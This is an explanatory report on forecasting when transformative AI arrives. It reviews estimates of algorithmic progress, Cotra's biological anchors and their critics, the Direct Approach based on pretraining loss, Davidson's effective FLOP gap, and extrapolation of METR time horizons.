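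Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. Capability scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates came from Epoch AI. For each level on the index, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60×.

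For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, after a gap of about seven and a half months. That is equivalent to a saving of about 40× a year. However, the newer model wrote far longer answers, and the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the training saving.

The individual lines are very noisy, ranging from 2× to 30,000× a year, and some rest on only two models. A commenter suspected that the result came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other objections still stand, because newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks and more chance of having seen the questions.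 Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The commenter still thought the method overestimated catch-up, but forecast a fall of about 13× for one level of the index, so both expected a rate well above 3×.

Neither figure measures how fast the requirement for the first transformative system is falling. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, and the first system of its kind has none. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without extending what the largest run can achieve. The catch-up rate does affect how long a lead would last. If the requirement fell 16-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's run in about six months. Growth in the rival's compute alone would take 17 months.

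### Better data and better models

Much of the saving from algorithmic progress seems to come from the training text rather than from cleverer training procedures. Patel and Han tested this by varying the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the design and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages from scrapes of the whole web.

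Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because each model had learned from different text and their losses could not be compared. The 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes, both measured at 10^19 FLOP, hardly depended on each other. Adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe could help without new data. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year.

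Work on model design still matters. Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make very large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show that benefit, since runs of that size were already feasible in 2019.

The data gain could also be smaller at the frontier because large models may benefit less from filtering. A small model has limited capacity, so its training text needs to be chosen carefully, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. Frontier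 developers also use a lot of synthetic text, written by models, and Patel and Han did not test how far that can stretch the supply.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Data filtering is one case where S depends on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out where Ho's 22,000× came from and found a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

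In one study, researchers began with a small Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were worth less than 2×. Combinations also gave less than the separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

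Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The gap kept widening because the LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Extrapolating these trends gives the Transformer an advantage of about 77× at 2017 compute budgets and 352× at the 2023 budget, which the researchers took to be 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

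Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's advice on splitting compute between model size and data also makes little difference to small runs, but it gave a 3.7× gain at the 2023 budget. All the other improvements together gave 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues expect from a decade of Moore's law.

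A made-up example shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose a new method doubles the value of a 10^23 FLOP run, and its multiplier grows with the cube root of compute:

S(C) = 2 × (C / 10^23)^(1/3)

| Compute spent (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | 4.3 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 9.3 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 20 | 2 × 10^27 |

If a new method multiplies effective compute by 2 for a small developer with 10^23 FLOP and by 20 for a large one with 10^26, the large developer's effective compute rises from 1,000 to 10,000 times the small one's. This affects whether a small developer could ever gain the lead. A forecaster who knows only the small developer's result, and assumes the multiplier is always 2, will also overestimate the requirement. For an ability that took 2 × 10^27 FLOP with the old method, the forecaster would predict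 10^27 with the new one, when it actually takes 10^26.

If budgets grow fivefold a year, the same method's multiplier rises 1.7-fold a year, which can look like a steady stream of inventions even though nobody has discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of successively larger models of this type grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming the design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

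The large estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond small experiments. The biggest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend lines by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either slope would change the result a lot. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, estimated more than 20,000×. The experiments also leave out better data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

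*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides some evidence for the constant multiplier. It tests whether the benefit of extra compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, has changed since late 2022. The estimated benefit was higher in every later period, but never by a statistically significant amount. For late 2023 to mid-2024 the slope was about a fifth steeper, so the test does not rule out a moderate change. The result is also compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the slope barely differed between a Transformer with 2017 features and a modern one. A constant multiplier may be a fair approximation when methods refine one design, but a poor one when the design changes.

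There are probably exceptions even among Transformers. Forethought points to two later estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may be another exception, because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds at the task. Forethought thinks this is likely but knows of no conclusive evidence.

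If most past gains did depend on scale, a halt in the growth of training runs would also slow the improvement in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better methods add nothing once there isn't enough compute to exploit them. It also suggests that past gains may have depended on scale partly because developers expected ever larger budgets and so looked for methods that would pay off at larger sizes. With fixed budgets, they would have had more reason to look for savings at the size those budgets allowed, but we can't tell from the historical record how many they would have found.

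## Training requirements estimated from the human brain

Forecasters need a starting figure for how much compute a transformative system would require before they can make much use of estimates of how fast methods improve. They have often taken that figure from the human brain, the only system known to be capable of the work. They first estimate how many operations per second would be enough to match a brain, and then how many operations it would take to train a model that powerful.

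### How much the brain computes

The best-known forecast of this kind relies on an estimate from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

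The central figure comes mainly from counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which connect to one another at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical spike, and Carlsmith assumed that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. This gives

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

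In simple models, computing how one spike affects the receiving neuron takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing whether each neuron fires adds 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s across the whole brain. Learning might fit within that range too, because many of the changes involved are slow. Most of the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, are slower or less precise than spikes, so Carlsmith doubted that they would add much.

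A second method scales up from a task that computers can already do. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 a second at the speed people recognise images. Carlsmith's middle guess was that human-level recognition would take 100 times as many, and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to the task. These figures imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The agreement with the estimate based on counting synapses is only weak support, because Carlsmith described the adjustments as "very made-up". The same method applied to neural-network models of the retina gives a much higher range, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

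Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that that number of bricks can make a bridge but not how few would do. The estimate also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal bandwidth it needs. The neuroscience behind the estimate is weak too. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

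Even if we knew how much compute it takes to run a brain, we would not know how much it takes to create one. Matching a brain requires software as well as fast hardware. Some people argue that one graphics card could do it, and an H100 is rated above 10^15 operations a second, but that rating covers only the hardware. In machine learning, training produces the software, and it takes far more compute than running the result. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as much compute to train as it uses to classify one image.

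### From running a model to training it

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned Carlsmith's figure into a training requirement for a model built with the methods of 2020. For most of the estimates, Cotra used this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words of text, for example). Cotra's central figure is 10^16, ten times the estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs.
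- **H** is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting text, but years for learning to run a company.
- **P** is the number of parameters, which the scaling laws call N. Cotra divided F by about 30, roughly in line with existing networks, to get 3 × 10^14.
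- **K and α** describe how much data a model of a given size needs. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model with P parameters has to train on K × P^α horizons' worth of experience.

Suppose the horizon is one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The number of horizons is

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

and the training requirement is

10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

The model would train on about 650 trillion years of experience, or two years for every parameter. Cotra's stated median for this case is 10^38. Multiplying the central values reproduces the medians only roughly, because Cotra combined whole probability distributions. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 2 × 10^32, 20 times the stated median of 10^31.

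The later scaling laws support the lower of those two figures. If a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, the rule C = 6ND gives about 10^31 FLOP.

Cotra was least sure about H, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, while ordinary training is extremely inefficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 years' worth of the video game StarCraft, whereas professionals need a few years. Training might therefore have to select for the ability to learn, as evolution did, and it could take months or years of experience to see which of two similar models learns better.

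Developers can also shorten the horizon in several ways. They can use human ratings to reward a decision long before its consequences arrive, and a model can learn to build long chains of reasoning out of short steps. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Cotra expected these techniques to take years to develop, so she considered short horizons more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

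### The six anchors

Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right about the minimum training requirement. Three use the formula with different horizons, a fourth uses it with far fewer parameters, and the other two count the brain's operations directly.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
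| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H of about a year, and up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
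| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs

10^15 × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

in its first 32 years, which is only about three times what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, somewhat arbitrarily, because models need far more experience than people and because babies may start with useful knowledge that evolution gave them. Human technologies also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. The result is 10^27.

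The last step, to 10^28, comes from an argument about markets. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10^23 FLOP, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 and partly discounted everything up to 10^27. That removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others. The same argument is one reason the lifetime anchor has such a low weight.

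The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than through all possible brains. A genome holds only about 750 million bytes, yet it specifies how a brain develops. If training could search through similarly compact specifications, it would need far fewer parameters and so far less data. Cotra was sceptical because no existing network did so much computation with so few parameters. On this anchor, training a mouse-sized model that learned new video games as fast as people do would have cost between $2 million and $3 million in 2020, but nobody had made such a model.

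For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a brain about the size of a nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

### How a requirement became a date

Cotra then used three trends to estimate when someone could afford to meet each requirement. As Epoch AI summarises them, spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better methods would halve the computation required roughly every two to three years. Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020.

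The table below is a simplified version of the calculation. It assumes that the requirement halves every three years and that the US economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Spending on largest run | FLOP per dollar | Efficiency relative to 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 3.2 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 32 | 7 × 10^30 |
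| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 320 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^35 |

Effective compute passes the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 around 2046. Cotra's full model, which combines all the anchors, gave about an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because of corrected assumptions about chips. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the original forecast used an outdated chip as its reference, assumed rental prices two to three times what large companies pay, and underestimated how much of a chip's rated speed a training run could use. The corrections raised the estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times the earlier figure.

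### Whether the brain is a useful yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about what one needs from what the other needs. For example, by Cotra's figures, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text using less computation than a brain performs in one lifetime, and it was much less useful than a person in almost every job. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant.

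Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but still found the method useful for setting limits. Training one huge model with existing methods is a brute-force route, and if it would work with a given amount of compute, the least demanding route can't need more. Cotra likewise expected the model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI in later decades, because the field would probably have found other routes by then.

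This defence works for the high anchors but not for the low ones. An upper limit holds if even one method would succeed with that much compute, so the differences Yudkowsky points out between brains and machines matter less. But the argument from the lifetime anchor that 10^28 FLOP would be enough holds only if the comparison between brains and machines is roughly right.

The evolution anchor should be the safest upper limit, but critics have found gaps in it. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main objections and their effects:

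- Cotra counted the animals' brains but not the world they lived in. One estimate for simulating an environment is between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60.
- Evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Only planets where it produced intelligent life have anyone to ask the question, so the typical cost could be up to a million times higher, or 10^47.
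- Evolution is a wasteful way to search. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, would have cut the anchor's weight to 3% for this reason.

Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated upper limits by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the sun into FLOP. They got 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of a human body and 6 × 10^40 at the efficiency of a human brain, both a little below Cotra's figure. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the luck objection still applies, because we can't infer from energy use on one successful planet how many planets failed.

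A molecular simulation seems a poor guide to what researchers would have to do. Cotra pointed out that they could use smaller populations and much clearer tests of ability than nature did. AlphaStar became an expert StarCraft player using less computation in all its training than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. A forecast depends on what engineers would need. The objections that lower the figure address this, while those that raise it mostly concern what evolution needed, so 10^41 looks more like an overestimate than an underestimate.

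### Whether one or two inputs decide the result

Another critic, nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate treatment of biology hid how much depended on a few other assumptions. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even rerunning evolution eventually becomes affordable, so the model largely amounts to a belief that Moore's law will continue. nostalgebraist added that the forecast of how much methods would improve rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had admitted spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

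An experiment with other people's inputs bears this out. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers on chip prices, spending and methods into Cotra's model, leaving the biological requirement alone. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending, which the superforecasters' answers implied would double only every 8.4 years. (They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and larger runs had already taken place by 2023.)

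In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed the inputs in the other direction and arrived at a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for treating highly uncertain rates of improvement as fixed numbers, which made the final range of dates too narrow.

### What went wrong with the date

By 2026 most forecasters expected AGI well before 2050, and Alexander examined why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. His main source was a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI data with the inputs used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who built a later model based on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and methods became 3 times as efficient each year.

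Cotra did well on physical compute. A billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. (The 2022 correction to chip prices would have made this prediction almost ten times too high unless spending was also lower, and Cotra did by then consider a billion-dollar run less likely.)

The large error was in methods, which Cotra and Davidson had assumed would improve by only about 30% a year. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers, 1.7-fold a year, but assumed slower progress because a transformative task would be broader and harder to optimise for directly. Alexander thinks the rate should have been adjusted up instead, because image classification at the level of 2012 was an easy target for which researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while frontier language models still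 had plenty of room for them. Using the original rate would have reduced the error, but it was still well short of threefold.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for AGI became 2030. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, so this is not quite a test of Cotra's model. But a rough calculation with Cotra's requirements gives a similar date. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. If that figure then grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach Cotra's medium-horizon median in early 2031.

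Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound but that one badly estimated input ruined the forecast. In response to Yudkowsky's objection, he notes that no new paradigm has replaced scaling neural networks. The closest candidate was models that reason at length before answering, but that change seemed too small to explain the error. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did. nostalgebraist was right to suspect that a few inputs determined the forecast date, though the decisive one turned out to be progress in methods, not Moore's law.

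### What survives of the requirement

The corrected date is weak evidence about whether the anchors were right. It matches what other forecasters now expect, not an observed event. Effective compute is also growing so fast that very different requirements lead to similar dates. By the same rough calculation, the short-horizon median would fall in late 2027 and the long-horizon median in 2034. The long-horizon requirement is ten million times larger but would be met only seven years later. Alexander makes the related point that using only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change the forecast.

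Existing models provide a more direct test. Cotra gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies had already tried, and one can now do the same with much larger training runs. The result depends on how fast methods have improved since 2020, because Cotra's figures are all for 2020 methods. The 10× rate below is the Epoch author's guess for all improvements, including those after pretraining.

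| Yearly improvement in methods | GPT-6 Astra in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Medium-horizon median with 2026 methods (FLOP) | The same with 2030 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (the rate Cotra assumed) | 5 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 3× | 7 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 10× | 9 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^24 |

If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the largest known training run is equivalent to about 70 times the lifetime anchor's median, so that anchor looks too low unless GPT-6 Astra already counts as transformative. At 10× a year, the run also exceeds the short-horizon median. If OpenAI is right that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, then AGI required somewhere around 10^30 to 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is below the medium-horizon anchor and far below the long-horizon one.

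Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because METR has measured models completing tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's H is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback, not the length of the tasks it can complete. Models that learned largely by predicting the next token can now do hours of human work, which suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks better than Cotra feared. Reinforcement learning does lengthen the horizon. A 15,000-word attempt is about an hour of subjective time at human reading speed, which falls in Cotra's medium range. Nothing in current training resembles a horizon of a year, although the abilities that models still lack, such as choosing good research directions, may require one.

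The upper limit has held up best. Cotra gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon requirement or less compute would be enough with 2020 methods, and progress since then gives no reason to lower that probability. But an upper limit of 10^38 is too loose to plan around. Even with the medium-horizon anchor, the table's last column ranges from less compute than GPT-4 used to millions of times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

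The anchors also cannot show whether the first transformative model would use close to the most compute available. Cotra asked when the largest affordable training run would meet the compute requirement, and treated that as roughly when a transformative model could appear. The forecast therefore assumes that the first such model will use close to the most compute available, so whether its date turns out right or wrong is not evidence for that assumption.

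## Training requirements estimated from what models can do

Nobody can test a brain-based estimate until a human-level system exists. Other forecasters measure something in existing models, such as how well they predict text or how long a task they can finish, and estimate how much more compute a model would need to reach a level that looks transformative.

### How long a model can pass for a person

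Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, base their estimate on pretraining loss. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that a good enough imitation of skilled work is as good as the work itself. For example, if an expert could not tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must have mastered the reasoning needed to write them. The method then requires finding how low the loss must be for the imitation to be that good.

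An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely a person and a model each are to write any given next token, reads a text one token at a time to decide which of them wrote it. The judge starts at even odds. If a person would write the next token with probability 0.03 and the model with probability 0.01, seeing it triples the odds in favour of a person. When a person did write the text, each token raises the logarithm of those odds by L − E on average, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss of a perfect predictor of human writing. That difference is the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula.

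Suppose the judge stops once the odds reach 10 to 1. The logarithm of the odds then has to move by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the number of tokens this takes is

T ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

Hoffmann's formula gives a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a reducible loss of about 0.22, so an ideal judge would need about ten tokens to tell its text from a human's. Human judges miss most of the evidence and need more text. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply T, the number of tokens an ideal judge needs, by a slowdown factor, s. Epoch AI polled its staff, whose median estimate of s was 53. At that value, a human judge would need about 550 tokens to identify the same model.

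To get a FLOP figure, one chooses a length and works backwards. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, approximates the reducible loss as 1,070 / C^0.154, where C is training compute. If T is now the number of tokens a human judge needs, then

C ≈ (1,070 × T / (s × ln 10))^(1/0.154)

Epoch AI's default range for T is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. Epoch puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600. At 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53, the loss has to come within 0.006 of the floor. Reaching that loss takes about 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP with 2022 methods.

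The exponent in the formula is about 6.5, so doubling the length takes 90 times as much compute, and small disagreements about either input become enormous:

| Judge's slowdown | FLOP for 5,600 tokens | FLOP for 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 8 × 10^38 |
| 53 | 3 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^34 |
| 290 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^29 |

The slowdowns of 10 and 290 are roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles from Epoch's poll. Liu tried to replace the poll with data from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown between 5 and 14. That would push the requirement towards the top row. But the bots were chat models told to play characters, so their text was probably easier to tell from human writing than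 their pretraining loss implies, and the true slowdown may be larger.

The constants of the scaling law matter almost as much. The corrected constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted in 2024 lower the central case from 1.5 × 10^34 to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, a factor of more than 200, although they hardly change the predicted loss of any model trained by then.

### Why the figure is a ceiling

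Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Training a model until nobody can tell its output from a person's is one way to get human-level work from it, but probably uses more compute than necessary. Liu took the argument further, estimating that a scaled-up GPT able to write convincing papers would cost about 200 years of world GDP, and concluding that the first AGI would almost certainly be something else.

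Reinforcement learning has since shown how loose the bound can be. o3 is hardly better than GPT-4o by loss, the only measure of models used in the Direct Approach, even though it is much more capable.

The bound could also be too low. A judge who reads only the finished paper might accept one whose data the model had invented. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, which would catch invented data, but a judge that strong would have a much lower slowdown than 53, which would raise the compute requirement. The scaling law also describes loss on web text, which could keep falling because the model is getting better at predicting forum posts, with little improvement in its ability to do science.

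Epoch AI lowered its own forecast because it thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high. It shrank the distance from 10^25 FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10^34 into about 3 × 10^31. Barnett's personal estimate was similar, at around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He gave it in reply to a critic of the Direct Approach's distribution, which peaked at about 10^35 FLOP. The critic thought that was far too high because developers would surely find something better than imitation. He preferred an estimate about four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or roughly 10^29 FLOP. Barnett answered that the distribution was not his own view, and that his 10^32 was in effective compute. He estimated that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth about three orders of magnitude, so 10^32 was only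 a little over two such steps beyond GPT-4.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

AI will presumably be able to do some jobs long before it can do all of them. Tom Davidson's 2023 model represents this with an "effective FLOP gap", the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks to that needed for AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His central guess was 10,000. He based the requirement for full automation on Cotra's anchors, multiplied by ten because doing every cognitive task is harder than being transformative. With 2020 methods, that put full automation at about 10^36 FLOP and the 20% level at 10^32.

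Even someone who distrusts the anchors can use the gap, because one could in principle observe when AI reaches 20%. If GPT-6 Astra is at that level, a 10,000-fold gap means full automation would take about 10^31 FLOP with 2026 methods. But nobody has a good count of the tasks that current models can do, and the 10,000 figure is a judgement based on little data.

Partial automation speeds up progress towards transformative AI because AI takes over some of the research that raises effective compute. If AI does 20% of the tasks in AI research, the same people can focus on the other 80%, and each of those tasks gets 1.25 times as much labour. At 80% automation, each remaining task gets five times as much.

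A simplified model shows the size of the effect. In this model, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year without AI's help, the rates Crox found in Epoch's data. The model also assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks, and that methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of the labour on each remaining task.

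| Tasks automated | Labour per remaining task | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to the next tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 12× | 0.92 |
| 40% | 1.7× | 15× | 0.85 |
| 60% | 2.5× | 20× | 0.76 |
| 80% | 5× | 42× | 0.62 |

Crossing the gap takes a little over three years, compared with almost four without AI's help. Most of the saving comes near the end. Davidson's full model also lets AI speed up chip design. In a model like this, automation brings the date forward but doesn't change how much effective compute the final system needs. More of that effective compute comes from better methods, however, so the physical training run can be smaller.

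### Extrapolating time horizons

By late 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thought it had better evidence than the brain could provide. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets the requirement for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

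The simplest forecast extends that line until it reaches a horizon long enough for an automated coder. This assumes that everything driving the trend, including compute growth, will continue at the same pace. One group of researchers assumed that methods improve in proportion to compute, and used OpenAI's projections of its own compute. They found that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than under the simple extrapolation.

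The AI Futures Model therefore fits the horizon to effective compute instead of dates, using estimates of how much effective compute the leading developer had when each AI model came out. A separate part of the model projects how fast effective compute will grow, given chips, staff and AI's help with research.

To convert horizons into compute, suppose in round numbers that the best model at the end of 2025 has a horizon of half an hour at 80% success, that the horizon has been doubling every four months, and that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. The horizon has then doubled three times for each tenfold rise in effective compute. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to grow 4,000-fold. That is 12 doublings, which would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so from that baseline,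 training an automated coder with 2025 methods would take 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, this forecast gives the end of 2029, the same as the simple extrapolation. If growth slows to fivefold a year, the date moves to autumn 2031. If AI's help raises growth to thirtyfold a year, the date moves to autumn 2028.

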